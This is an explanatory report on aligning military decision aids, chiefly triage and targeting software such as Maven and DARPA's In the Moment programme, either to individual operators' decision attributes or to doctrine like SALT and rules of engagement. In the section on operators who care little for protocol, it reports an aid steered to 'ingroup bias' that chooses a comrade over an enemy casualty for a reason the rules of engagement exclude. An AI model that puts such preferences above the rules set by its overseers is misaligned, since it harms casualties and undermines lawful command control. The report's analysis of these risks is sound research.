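# Aligning battlefield decision aids to the operator or to doctrine

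## Decision aids and the standards they could follow

A battlefield decision aid is software that recommends or ranks courses of action for a human decision-maker, or makes the decision if that person delegates it. The operator is the person who uses the aid at the point of decision, such as a medic with several wounded, a targeting officer with a list of possible strikes, or a staff officer comparing plans. Some of these decisions have a correct answer. In others, experienced people who know the same facts would choose differently, so the aid's builders have to decide whose choice it should reproduce. The two candidates are the operator and the force, as represented by its written protocols, its commanders' orders and the law that binds it. An aid's alignment target is the standard that its builders want its recommendations to match.

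### What the software does

The most prominent aid in service is Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every US combatant command, the top-level headquarters for American military operations, already uses it. CSIS, a Washington think tank, explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that the system pools intelligence feeds (179 sources at US Central Command in 2024) and uses computer-vision models to find possible targets in live satellite or drone video. It marks each one with a yellow box, and the operator can act on it from the same screen. Maven mostly makes targeting faster and reduces the number of people it takes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that an Army corps using Maven did with a team of 20 the targeting work that had taken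 2,000 people in 2003.

Medical aids are more modest and serve triage, the sorting of casualties by urgency and chance of survival when there are too many to treat at once. One, a US Army phone app called APPRAISE-HRI, takes heart rate and blood pressure from a monitor on the patient and estimates the risk of uncontrolled bleeding.

How much of the decision stays with the operator varies by use. Some aids only inform the operator. The regulatory entry for APPRAISE-HRI, reproduced in Innolitics' *APPRAISE-HRI*, describes the app as "not intended to diagnose or direct treatment". Others recommend an answer. *Decision Support System Proposal for Medical Evacuations in Military Operations* describes software that reads a soldier's vital signs and suggests a triage colour, in one example yellow, with a 74% chance of survival. Medical staff still make the final decision. Adding a recommendation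 seems to matter. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni and Kim (2025) tested both forms of support on 35 medical providers treating simulated trauma cases, and found that providers who saw information together with a recommendation were more likely to decide correctly than those with no AI support. Because the experiment relied on cases with a correct decision, it does not show what an aid should recommend when there is none.

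Decision aids can also rank options. Manson reported for Bloomberg News in March 2026 that Maven helps to select targets and pairs them with weapons, which means putting some options ahead of others. Any ranking reflects a judgement about what matters most, even if the operator can still pick the last option, and an operator with thirty seconds to decide may look only at the first.

At the far end the operator delegates, and the aid's choice takes effect without anyone reviewing it. In its call for research proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, seeks software that can take over triage decisions in this way, with the human "off the loop". Humr and Canan (2024), in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, measured willingness to delegate separately from taking advice. They showed 192 people, 43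 of them students at a graduate school for military officers, a series of images that a simulated AI had labelled. Some participants had to agree or disagree with each label, others only acknowledged it, and everyone then rated how likely they would be to delegate the task to the AI in future. Those who had judged the labels were more willing to delegate. Participants were not told that the AI was right only 48% of the time. Willingness to delegate can evidently rise for reasons that have little to do with how good the software is.

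Another gap between the research and the weapons is that military scientists study delegation to AI in medicine, while the official position in targeting is that people make the final decisions. Pathfinder International's *Military medics trial AI to support battlefield decision-making* reports that British and American researchers ran trials in England in October 2025 on whether medics would trust an AI with life-and-death decisions. On targeting, the American admiral Brad Cooper wrote in a March 2026 post, quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". An experiment on which aid a medic would delegate to is therefore, at best, indirect evidence about a targeting officer who reads a ranked list.

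### Competence and alignment

An aid can fail by getting the facts wrong, which is a problem of competence. APPRAISE-HRI would fail in this way if it put a bleeding soldier in the low-risk group. Its makers could check for that because it later becomes clear whether a patient had a haemorrhage. *FDA clears first AI software for hemorrhage triage of combat casualties* (Lagasse, 2024) reports that they trained the algorithm on data from about 2,000 trauma patients, then ran a blinded study on records from 6,000 more, at nine sites, to see whether it sorted them into the right one of three risk groups. Such a problem may be very hard to solve (this work took more than two decades), but everyone agrees on what success would look like.

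An aid can also get every fact right and still make a choice that a competent expert would reject. *ALIGN* (2025), which presents a tool for steering language models towards chosen values, gives an example. A thief and the person who tried to stop the thief are both hurt, the thief more seriously. The baseline aid, which has no alignment target, treats the thief first because the injuries are worse. When a prompt tells the model to give weight to moral desert, it treats the other person first, citing greater "moral merit". More patient records would not show which answer is correct, because the disagreement is over what should count. Choosing between operator and doctrine is part of this alignment problem. The tendencies that drive such choices, such as a leaning towards moral desert or an aversion to risk, are called decision-maker attributes.

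Ordinary medical question sets score a model against known answers. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) instead uses scenarios in which each option expresses a high or low level of some attribute, and an option counts as right only if it matches the target the tester has set.

Disagreement among experts is the usual sign of an alignment problem, and it is common in triage, but it doesn't prove that a decision has no right answer. In a civilian study, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Application Provides Accurate Medical Triage Advice When Compared to Consensus*, an emergency physician and a physician assistant agreed on only 28 of 50 written cases. Six other emergency physicians then took 26 cases that had divided opinion in the first round, and were unanimous on nine. The researchers then asked the six for a consensus decision on all 26 and judged the software against it.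 If discussion can resolve a disagreement, some of it probably came from oversight or haste, and an aid that copied each doctor's first answer would copy those mistakes too. DARPA's definition of a difficult decision requires both that trusted decision-makers often disagree and that there is no right answer. The second condition is much harder to establish, and anyone who wants to align an aid to a person rather than a rulebook has to show that it holds.

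An aid can also be aligned to people other than its operator. The same call gives the hypothetical example of soldiers with little medical training using an aid modelled on a group of highly experienced triage experts. A separate example is an aid tuned to the one commander who runs a combat hospital. An aid modelled on experts could differ from its user's judgment nearly as often as a printed protocol would.

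### What doctrine claims for itself

The other standards come from the military force. In the strict sense, doctrine means the principles and procedures that a force publishes and teaches, including triage protocols. Commander's intent and rules of engagement are orders that guide an operator in a similar way. Commander's intent is a commander's short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. Rules of engagement set out when, where, how and against whom troops may use force. Unless qualified, "doctrine" here covers all three, because the force sets them rather than the operator.

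An aid aligned to doctrine would still need to leave room for judgement, because doctrine is meant to be applied with judgement. The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) defines Army doctrine as "authoritative but requires judgment in application", and the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* uses almost the same words. American joint doctrine, which covers all the services, gives more weight to individual judgement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Publications* page calls it "official advice" and has stated since January 2019 that "the judgment of the commander is paramount in all situations". However, this gives priority to the commander's judgement, and a medic or targeting officer is usually someone else's subordinate.

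The Army primer describes most doctrine, including tactics and techniques, as descriptive, which means that soldiers use judgement to adapt it to circumstances. A smaller part is prescriptive, and soldiers follow it exactly. For example, the nine-line message that requests a medical evacuation always has the same format. The primer lists reasons why some doctrine has to be prescriptive, including obedience to the laws of war and national law, and the control measures that keep units from firing on each other.

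A medic must send the evacuation request in the fixed format and obey the law of war, but may have latitude over much else. By the Army's own account, software that applied every page of doctrine rigidly would misapply most of it. An aid could also copy a medic's personal inclination to follow protocol, since "protocol focus" is one of the six attributes in the triage scenarios that *ALIGN* uses. An aid aligned to a medic with a strong protocol focus might be hard to tell from one aligned to the protocol. The two camps disagree about who should supply the judgement where doctrine leaves room for it, and whether an operator's preferences may influence a recommendation where doctrine leaves none.

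### One seat, three casualties

An invented case makes the dispute concrete. A medic has one seat on an evacuation vehicle and three casualties:

- **A** is a soldier of the medic's own unit with a leg wound. The bleeding is under control, and A could soon return to duty.
- **B** is a captured enemy fighter with a chest wound, survivable if treated now.
- **C** is an allied soldier with a head wound who is unlikely to live.

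A medic who favours their own unit would give the seat to A. SALT (Sort, Assess, Lifesaving interventions, Treatment/Transport) has been the mass-casualty protocol in US Army medical doctrine since 2021. Under SALT, B would get the seat, because prompt treatment can save B, while A can wait and C will probably die anyway. If the intent were to keep every fighter in the line, A would get the seat, provided that evacuation got A back to the unit sooner. Under the law of war, only urgent medical reasons may set the order of treatment, whichever side the wounded fought on, so B would go ahead of A.

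Two of these standards favour A and two favour B, but standards that agree here can disagree in other cases. If A came from a different company of the same army, the medic's loyalty to their own unit would no longer favour A, but the commander's intent still would. If B were instead one of the medic's own comrades, loyalty, the protocol and the law would all favour B, and only the intent might still favour A. A single scenario can therefore show which casualty an aid puts first without showing which standard it follows.

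Ranking all the patients distinguishes the standards better than choosing one passenger. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues use an attribute they call affiliation focus, which is how much a person prioritizes patients by how closely they are associated with the person's own unit. A medic high in affiliation focus would presumably rank A first, the allied soldier C second and the enemy fighter B last. SALT would rank B first and C last.

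C's place in the order depends on scarcity. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), a study of trade-offs in triage, quotes medical guidance on switching from treating the "sickest first" to treating those "most likely to survive" first when resources run short. Nobody would need to choose if there were three seats, but if there were only one, a medic who followed the usual hospital practice of taking the sickest patient might well send C, and the seat would probably save no one. The aid's competence matters too. The case stipulates that C is unlikely to live, but a real aid would have to estimate C's chances, and a bad estimate would make the recommendation unreliable under any standard that gives weight to survival.

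### The positions and where they part

The makers of an aid for this medic could align it to the individual operator, so that a medic who favours their own unit gets recommendations that favour it too. They could instead align it to a triage protocol, to the commander's intent, or to the rules of engagement together with the law of war. They could also use a layered design, in which doctrine and law fix the permitted options and the aid chooses among them according to the operator's preferences. If the law rules out A while B's need is more urgent, this medic's loyalty would have little effect on a layered aid's recommendation. It would have much more effect if three casualties had equally urgent wounds.

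These positions differ on four issues: trust, accountability, consistency and drift. A medic who would have sent A may not act on an aid that recommends B, let alone delegate to it. If B dies waiting because the software had learned the medic's own loyalties, accountability is hard to assign, since the medic, the makers and the commander who approved the aid all contributed to the result. The aid is inconsistent if it sends different casualties for two medics a kilometre apart who face the same three wounds. A medic's judgement after two days without sleep may also differ from the judgement the makers measured, and an aid tuned to that medic has to follow the change or ignore it. Doctrine changes too, though more slowly and through published revisions. The U.S. Army counted 22 editions of its main operations manual between 1905 and 2019, about one every five years.

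## Aligning the aid to the individual operator

The fullest case for aligning an aid to its operator comes from In the Moment (ITM), the research programme that DARPA opened with its 2022 call for triage software. DARPA now says ITM investigates whether aligning AI to individual people affects their willingness to delegate to it in high-stakes fields such as medicine and security. Of the programme's contractors, Raytheon BBN Technologies and Soar Technology measure how people decide, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the aids, and CACI runs the evaluations (DARPA, 2023). Most of the evidence for this position comes from these organisations' reports on their own work.

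### The argument for the operator

The argument starts from decisions that DARPA calls difficult, which have no agreed right answer. Armed forces can't judge software on these decisions by how often it is right, and DARPA concluded that "a different basis for trust must be found". Most of the programme's examples are medical, but CSIAC, a Pentagon-sponsored information centre, gives a tactical one in which two experienced leaders in the same battlefield situation may choose different tactics.

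According to ITM, experts who know the same facts and are equally skilled decide differently because their decision-maker attributes differ. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gives as examples an expert's values, how much information they want before deciding, and how they handle uncertainty. If these attributes are stable, researchers can measure them in advance and predict what a person would do in a case they have never seen.

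ITM defines trust as willingness to hand over a difficult decision. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, notes that AI researchers often tie trust to technical performance, such as a low error rate. ITM looks instead at human characteristics that software could copy, such as risk tolerance or rule following. Its hypothesis is that people delegate more readily to a person or system that decides as they do. Early ITM trials failed to confirm this, but later ones supported it.

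If all of that holds, an aid's makers should set it to the individual who will rely on it. DARPA's combat-hospital commander would probably be held responsible for every decision made there, including the software's, so DARPA reasons that the commander will let the software act unsupervised only if it is closely aligned with them. The argument is strongest in this case, because the person whose values the aid copies also answers for the result. It is weaker for a junior medic, whose superiors answer for much of what the medic does.

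Another argument for aligning the aid to the operator doesn't depend on delegation. An aid with no alignment target still has priorities, which it acquired in training. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, inferred a model's implicit priorities from its behaviour. It found that much of one deployed tool's unsafe default behaviour arose because nobody had specified how to weigh under-triage (rating a patient as less urgent than they are) against over-triage. Some set of priorities will fill such a gap, and a defender of the operator can argue that a trained medic on the spot is a better source for them than a model's training data.

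The argument that people would delegate more to an aid like themselves supports building one only if more delegation is good and their judgement is worth copying. DARPA assumes the second condition. Throughout its call, it refers to "trusted" decision-makers and supposes that any individual chosen as a target belongs to the trusted group or resembles it, which is not true of a medic fresh from training.

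DARPA's complaint about existing autonomous systems is also a good reason to want an adjustable aid, but one that adjusts to orders rather than to a medic's personal preferences. Developers of self-driving cars set the car's risk tolerance in advance. DARPA objects that a fixed setting would not suit the military, because rules of engagement and commander's intent vary from one situation to the next and may change quickly within one.

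DARPA planned a two-year first phase on triage in small units, in which developers would align their aids to a group of trusted people, or more exactly to the largest cluster within the group. An 18-month second phase, on mass casualties, would align the aids to a single person. DARPA expected this to be harder because one person's choices vary less than a group's, which gives an aid a narrower range of choices to match. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the second phase began in April 2025 and added cyber security as a field. It also requires aids to handle several attributes at once, and raises the goal for how often people prefer an aligned aid to the baseline from 60% to 85%.

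### Are the attributes stable?

The method depends on people having attributes that remain stable long enough to measure. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, argue that these attributes are stable and only their expression varies. In their example, a medic who wants to save as many lives as possible may start with the casualties who have the best odds and, with the same goal, turn to the most critical once enough of the first group are safe.

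That is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because circumstances can explain almost any inconsistency. To test it properly, researchers would have to state beforehand which circumstances should change the medic's choice. DARPA was more cautious in 2022. It wanted an aid to show a person's attributes in the same contexts as the person does because, it said, attributes "may change across scenarios".

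A simpler check is to ask people the same question more than once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) did this in two studies, with 30 and 82 people recruited online. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Some pairs were repeated in every session, with their details shuffled. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals almost never changed their answer. On the controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer 10 to 18% of the time on average.

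*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers to the same case 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Models trained to predict each participant's choices had an error rate 5 to 16% higher for the least stable participants than for the stable ones.

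The participants were members of the public with no time pressure and no medical duty, so the percentages may not carry over to medics. The pattern is still awkward for ITM, because answers were least consistent on contested cases, which the programme exists to handle. But a person who gives the same answer to a hard case more than 80% of the time clearly has a tendency worth measuring, so the pattern doesn't refute the programme's premise.

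Inconsistent answers limit how closely an aid can match its operator. If a medic gives their usual answer to a hard case 86% of the time, an aid that always answers that case the same way can match at most 86% of the medic's answers. A profile of the operator also records some noise along with their values. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants had simplified their reasoning from one session to the next, while others wavered without any pattern. A builder would want the aid to follow a considered change of mind and ignore a lapse of attention, but a record of choices alone doesn't distinguish the two.

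The best evidence on the other side comes from ITM's latest evaluation. McVay and colleagues first measured the attributes of military medical staff with assessment questions, then had them perform triage in a virtual-reality scene where they could move and act freely. The attribute scores predicted the order in which the staff treated casualties, whom they evacuated, how they tagged the wounded and how they reacted to a threat. So the attributes reflect how people act as well as how they answer questions, at least over the course of a study.

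### No agreed list

Even if attributes are stable, builders need to know which ones to copy. In its 2025 answers to applicants, DARPA said that there is no canonical set and added, "We need to understand what to align to." The attributes have also changed from one ITM study to the next.

| Study | Attributes |
|---|---|
| *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* | Protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert, utilitarianism |
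| Cohn and colleagues, first study | Willingness to deny care, quality of life, mission success |
| Cohn and colleagues, test of metrics | Maximization, orthodoxy, sacred values |
| Cohn and colleagues, later studies | Most lives saved, quality of life |
| McVay and colleagues | Merit focus, affiliation focus, personal safety, search or stay |

Some of the change is only in the names. Merit focus, the tendency to rank patients by their moral responsibility for what happened, is close to the earlier attribute of moral desert. Personal safety and "search or stay" are new. The first is how far someone puts their own safety first when triage becomes dangerous, and the second is the choice between looking for more casualties and treating the one at hand.

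A field this young can be expected to revise its list of attributes, but the criteria for including them are more troubling. DARPA wants attributes that generalise across fields and predict trust. An attribute that matters a great deal to the wounded but doesn't affect whether a medic delegates could fail that test. The list would then describe what makes medics comfortable with an aid, which may not be what should guide triage.

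### Measuring a person

Measurement begins with probes, which are single decisions placed inside a scenario. In one probe from Cohn and colleagues, the medic sees two casualties and picks one of five courses of action. The probe is designed to measure the preference for saving the most lives. A high scorer favours the casualty more likely to survive, and a low scorer favours the more critical one. Each possible answer has a value on this attribute, for example from 0 to 1. In the first study, subject-matter experts supplied these values.

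A medic who answers ten probes leaves ten values. Averaging them would lose a lot, since a medic who always takes a middle course and one who swings between the extremes both average 0.5. Cohn and colleagues therefore keep the spread, and treat the person's profile on each attribute as a probability distribution. To draw a smooth curve through a handful of answers they use a kernel density estimate, which puts a small bump on each observed value and adds the bumps up:

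f(x) = (1 / nh) × Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

The medic's n scores are x₁ to xₙ, K is the shape of the bump (often a bell curve) and h is its width. Setting h too large blurs real differences between answers, and setting it too small gives every answer its own peak.

The aid then answers the same probes and acquires a profile of its own. To compare the two profiles the researchers use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from the average of both:

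JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x) / M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x) / M(x)]

P is the medic's distribution, Q is the aid's, and M(x) is ½[P(x) + Q(x)]. For smooth curves, an integral replaces the sum. The result is 0 bits when the distributions are identical and 1 bit when they do not overlap. Subtracting it from 1 would give a score on the scale DARPA proposed, from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (full alignment).

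If a medic picks the "most lives" option in 80% of two-option probes and an aid picks it in 50%, M is 65% for that option and 35% for the other. The two sums are 0.078 and 0.068, and their average, the divergence, is about 0.07 bits. If the aid picks it in only 20%, M is an even split, both sums are 0.278, and the divergence is about 0.28 bits. If the aid also picks it in 80%, the divergence is zero.

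An aid can have a lower divergence from the medic yet agree with the medic less often. One that always picks "most lives" would agree with this medic in 80% of cases and have a divergence of 0.11 bits, while one that tosses a coin would agree half the time and have a divergence of 0.07. Even a divergence of zero does not guarantee agreement. Over 100 probes, the medic and the aid could each choose "most lives" 80 times and still disagree on 40 probes, if their exceptions fell in different places. Comparing distributions shows whether two decision-makers have the same overall leaning, but a medic with one casualty to choose will care more about whether the aid agrees on that casualty.

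The first study by Cohn and colleagues tested the measurement on ten participants, some medical professionals and some laypeople, who worked through three written scenarios, which yielded 28 probe responses. When plotted by attribute, the responses fell into clusters, which the researchers read as distinct styles of judgement. This shows that the method can tell participants apart, but ten people are too few to show that the same styles would appear in another group.

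A later internal test supported the decision to keep the whole distribution. When the alignment target was a single number, scores bunched between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for aids the researchers had designed to make ideally aligned choices. Targets based on kernel density estimates spread the scores out and made good matches easier to tell from bad ones.

The number of questions remains a problem. Preliminary analysis suggested that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario. The researchers used fewer and relied on the density estimate to fill in the curve, but smoothing can't add information missing from the answers, and about 12 probes per attribute were too few. If each of four attributes needed its own scenario, a full profile would take 120 to 200 questions. That is within DARPA's limit of "hundreds" for a whole field, but it is a lot for every medic in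 a battalion to answer.

Cohn and colleagues have since tried to learn more from each answer. They first give the probes to a larger calibration group and record how people with different attribute levels tend to respond. They then infer a new person's profile by comparing that person's answers with these patterns, instead of relying on fixed scores from experts. They report that this gives more accurate profiles.

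### Steering the model

The simplest way to make the aid follow an operator's profile is to write the profile into the system prompt, the instructions a language model receives before the case itself. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* used prompts that defined an attribute and described how a person high or low in it behaves, then added a voting step. The model answered each scenario five times under the prompt for the wanted level and five times under the prompt for its opposite. Answers under the first prompt counted for the option they chose, answers under the second counted against it, and the option with the highest total won.

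In case-based retrieval, the aid stores earlier triage decisions, indexed by medical details and the decision-maker's profile, and looks for past cases that resemble the new one on both counts. It then adapts the decisions made in those cases to the new one. An aid set to match a resolute medic would draw on cases in which the medic followed a plan through, and one set to match a less resolute medic would draw on cases in which the plan changed with conditions. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios* describes a system of this kind, whose designers want it to give reasons a person can follow.

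A more recent method takes the final choice away from the language model. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, have the model score every option on every attribute, with five similar worked examples for guidance. A simple formula then selects the option whose scores lie nearest to the target:

distance = √ Σ (sₖ − tₖ)²

Here sₖ is the option's score on attribute k and tₖ is the target's. The medic with one evacuation seat and three casualties can serve as an example, using invented scores for affiliation focus and saving the most lives, in that order. A, the comrade with the leg wound, scores 1.0 and 0.3. B, the enemy fighter with the treatable chest wound, scores 0.0 and 1.0. C, the dying ally, scores 0.5 and 0.1. If the medic's target is 0.9 and 0.4, A is nearest, at a distance of 0.14. If the target is 0.2 and 0.9, B is nearest, at 0.22.

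The model scores the options once, and the aid can then serve any number of operators without running the model again. An operator or investigator can also see from the scores why one casualty came out ahead. But the formula can go badly wrong for operators with middling targets. A medic who sends comrades like A half of the time and savable patients like B the other half might end up with a target of 0.5 on both attributes. The nearest option is then C, whom this medic would never have sent. The formula treats being torn between two considerations as wanting a casualty who is average on both. Adams and colleagues allow for other formulas that weight attributes by user or context, and Kitware has since added a step that predicts which attributes are relevant to a given case.

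### How well steering works

The 2024 tests of prompting and voting used 62 scenarios and small open models that are now long outdated. The best of them, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, matched about half of its targets without steering. With the prompt and the vote together, it matched 83% of the high targets and 86% of the low ones. Falcon hardly responded to steering and did worse with it on high targets.

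*ALIGN* repeated the test in 2025 with four newer models. The baseline aids scored 50% or just under, and prompting alone raised this to between 66 and 75%. Kaleido, a model built to judge whether an option supports or opposes a stated value, scored 81 to 83%. The scores for single attributes are based on very few answers. Protocol focus, for example, has three scenarios, each scored against a high and a low target, so the 83% that three of the prompted models scored on it is five right answers out of six.

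The baseline's 50% follows from the scoring and doesn't indicate guessing. A baseline aid never sees the target, so it gives the same answer whether the target is high or low, and is right on one of the two. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the two halves separately, which shows strong leanings that the average hides. Unsteered GPT-4 matched 85.5% of high targets and 14.5% of low ones, for an average of exactly 50%.

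Those leanings partly persist after steering. Chen and colleagues corrected frequent errors in the original 62 scenarios and expanded the set to 200. Their method has the model list the relevant facts, weight them and calculate which option scores best. With it, GPT-4o reached 79% overall, with 90.5% on high targets and 68% on low ones. An operator whose values resemble the model's defaults would therefore get a closer match than one whose values oppose them. This is a drawback for a technique meant to serve people with different values, although the voting step in the 2024 tests had mostly closed the gap.

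Matching a whole person means matching several attributes at once. Adams and colleagues tested their scoring method on two collections of chatbot conversations, one labelled for moral values and the other for qualities such as helpfulness. The method outperformed both prompting and Kaleido, and its accuracy improved as the target included more attributes. *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, by Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, reports an average gain of 31% in alignment score over the baseline on ITM's military triage scenarios. That score compares the average attribute value of the aid's choices with the target, so an aid that consistently makes moderate choices can score the same as one that alternates between extremes.

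ITM's latest results come closest to what the argument requires. McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. The aligned aids matched their targets significantly better than the baseline on all four attributes tested separately, on several made-up pairs of attributes, and on four-attribute targets taken from real participants. The advantage held across different language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek.

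This is good evidence that builders can steer a model towards a particular medic, but weaker evidence that they need to. The baseline has no target, so it is easy to beat. A harder comparison would be an aid set to the average medic or to a respected colleague. McVay and colleagues also found that the difference between aligned and baseline aids was larger than the variation in scores among the people. If medics differ from each other less than they all differ from an unsteered model, an aid set to the group might provide much of the benefit without individual testing.

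All of this evidence on military decisions comes from triage. Cohn and colleagues expect the approach to carry over to command systems and rules of engagement but did not test it there. A targeting officer's attributes may be harder to measure, or may matter less compared with the intelligence on the target.

### An operator who cares little for protocol

None of the steering methods requires the target to be a person. Kitware (2025) lists triage tagging, which sorts casualties into immediate, delayed, minimal and expectant, as one use of the same ALIGN system. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, plain-language instructions moved capable models towards whatever clinical priorities the instructions specified. A medical command could write such instructions as easily as a medic could. The success of steering therefore supports aligning an aid to doctrine as much as aligning it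 to the operator. The distinct claim on the operator's side is that a person's own attributes should be the target.

One of those attributes is a person's attitude to the rules. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* defines protocol focus as the tendency to prioritise by rule rather than make exceptions for the particulars of a case. Someone high in it sticks to the rules even when that seems to waste time or effort, while someone low in it looks for exceptions. An aid faithfully aligned to an operator low in protocol focus will also look for exceptions, so its departures from protocol are by design.

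Other attributes can have the same effect. In a worked example from Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, an Army medic is treating casualties after an attack on a remote base. Under the scenario's rules of engagement, the medic must treat American and non-American casualties neutrally. Patient A is a soldier from the medic's unit with substantial internal injuries, and patient B is an enemy with a severe puncture wound to the thigh. The baseline aid cites the rules and chooses B. When the aid is given a target of 90 out of 100 for "ingroup bias" (an earlier name for something close to affiliation focus), it chooses A because A "has closer group affiliation". A medic might defend treating A first on medical grounds, but the aid's reason was one that the rules exclude. Whether the law ever allows such a reason is a separate question.

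A supporter of ITM could reply that nobody proposes to copy every prejudice a medic has, and that the programme works with people whom the force already trusts. DARPA also planned for a separate team to advise on law, policy and ethics. But ITM's technical design gives the rules no special protection. In its 2022 call, DARPA listed rules of engagement and commander's intent among the documents that supply an aid with background knowledge, and asked for algorithms that "balance" information about the situation with a preference for the chosen attributes. In an aid built that way, the operator's profile can outweigh a rule that the aid has been given.

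## Aligning the aid to a triage protocol

An aid aligned to a triage protocol sorts casualties by the protocol's rules, whatever the medic using it would prefer. A medic low in protocol focus would often disagree with the aid.

The U.S. Army's triage protocol is SALT, which began as a civilian standard. *Mass Casualty Triage* (Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2008) describes how a committee of American emergency and trauma specialists examined nine existing systems and found that none had enough evidence behind it to become a national guideline. The committee combined parts of most of them into SALT and relied on its members' opinion where data were lacking. The Army adopted SALT in 2021 in the manual *Medical Platoon* (ATP 4-02.4). The Army's *Medical Center of Excellence Unveils Its Medical Platoon Doctrine Publication* presents the manual as guidance for the platoons that provide medical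 support to battalions.

### SALT step by step

The responder starts with global sorting, shouting for everyone who can walk to go to a designated place and then for everyone else to wave. The responder then examines people one by one, starting with those who lie still or have an obvious threat to life, such as heavy bleeding. People who waved or moved purposefully come next, and the walkers come last.

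Individual assessment begins with lifesaving interventions, which are quick treatments the responder gives before choosing a category. As needed, the responder controls major bleeding, opens the airway, relieves trapped air in the chest and injects antidotes, and may give a child two rescue breaths. Responders give only treatments they know how to give and have supplies for.

The category then depends on a few questions, which University of Rochester Medical Center's *SALT Triage* sets out as a flow chart:

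1. Is the casualty breathing? If not, the category is Dead (black).
2. Does the casualty obey commands or move purposefully, have a pulse in the limbs, breathe without distress, and have any major bleeding under control?
3. If all four answers are yes, are the injuries minor? Minor injuries make the casualty Minimal (green), and anything worse makes the casualty Delayed (yellow).
4. If any answer is no, is the casualty likely to survive given current resources? The category is Immediate (red) if so and Expectant (grey) if not.

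According to *Field Triage*, a guide from the medical supplier North American Rescue, Immediate casualties generally get treatment and transport first, then Delayed, then Minimal. Expectant casualties get treatment and transport when resources permit. Responders keep reassessing everyone, because casualties can deteriorate and more help can arrive.

Most of these questions concern signs that a responder can check in seconds, but whether an injury is minor and whether someone is likely to survive are matters of judgement. The likelihood of survival also depends on the resources available, which a responder can't learn by examining the patient. Lerner and colleagues point out that 30 victims with four ambulances pose a different problem from 30 victims with sixteen. They also allow an inexperienced responder to tag patients Immediate instead of Expectant until someone more senior arrives.

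People who apply SALT in good faith can therefore disagree. In *Tabletop Application of SALT Triage to 10, 100, and 1000 Pediatric Victims* (2020), three trained raters sorted the records of 247 injured children, imagining each child as one of 10, 100 or 1,000 victims. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for no more agreement than chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.37 to 0.59 in the smallest event and from 0.05 to 0.36 in the largest. Records of children are weak evidence about wounded soldiers, but the two judgement questions are the same for both. Anyone who builds SALT into an aid has to decide how the software will handle those questions, and that decision can matter as much as the choice of SALT.

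In the single-seat evacuation case, A, the comrade with the leg wound, passes all four checks and is either Minimal or Delayed, depending on whether the wound counts as minor. B, the enemy fighter with the chest wound, is presumably struggling to breathe but likely to survive, so B is Immediate. C, the ally with the head wound, doesn't respond to commands and will probably die, so C is Expectant. B therefore gets the seat. The flow chart has no question about which side a casualty fought on, so the medic's loyalty to A could affect the result only by biasing one of the two judgements.

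Small changes to the case can put two casualties in the same category, and SALT does not rank casualties within a category. If trapped air is causing B's distress and the medic relieves it with a needle, B may then pass all four checks and become Delayed, which may also be A's category. If the medic is inexperienced and does not use the Expectant category, C becomes Immediate, the same as B.

### Why a force would choose the protocol

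An armed force can teach a protocol to thousands of people, check whether they follow it, and use its terms from the point of injury to the hospital. It can't do any of this with a profile of one medic's attributes, which may take more than a hundred questions to measure. A surgeon further from the front who has never met the medic can't tell from the profile why one casualty was given priority over another. A surgeon who sees a red SALT tag knows that the casualty failed at least one of four known checks and that somebody thought the casualty could live.

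SALT appears to be quick to teach. In *Addressing the Triage Training Gap*, Kelly (2026) reports on 128 soldiers in non-medical jobs at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, who watched a 22-minute video on SALT between January and May 2025. They tagged casualties in the same 15 written scenarios before and after watching.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 48.3% | 82.1% |
| Over-triage | 28.0% | 9.9% |
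| Under-triage | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Critical errors | 12.9% | 1.9% |

Critical errors are those that risk death or irreversible harm. The project had no control group, and repeating the scenarios may have helped the soldiers, although nobody told them the correct answers. They took the second test on paper, without stress and straight after the video, so how much they would remember months later is unknown. Part of the low starting score must reflect unfamiliarity with SALT's categories rather than poor instincts about who needs help. Still, practice alone seems unlikely to explain the 34-point gain, and the final score is within the 75 to 83% that Kelly cites from earlier studies of brief SALT training.

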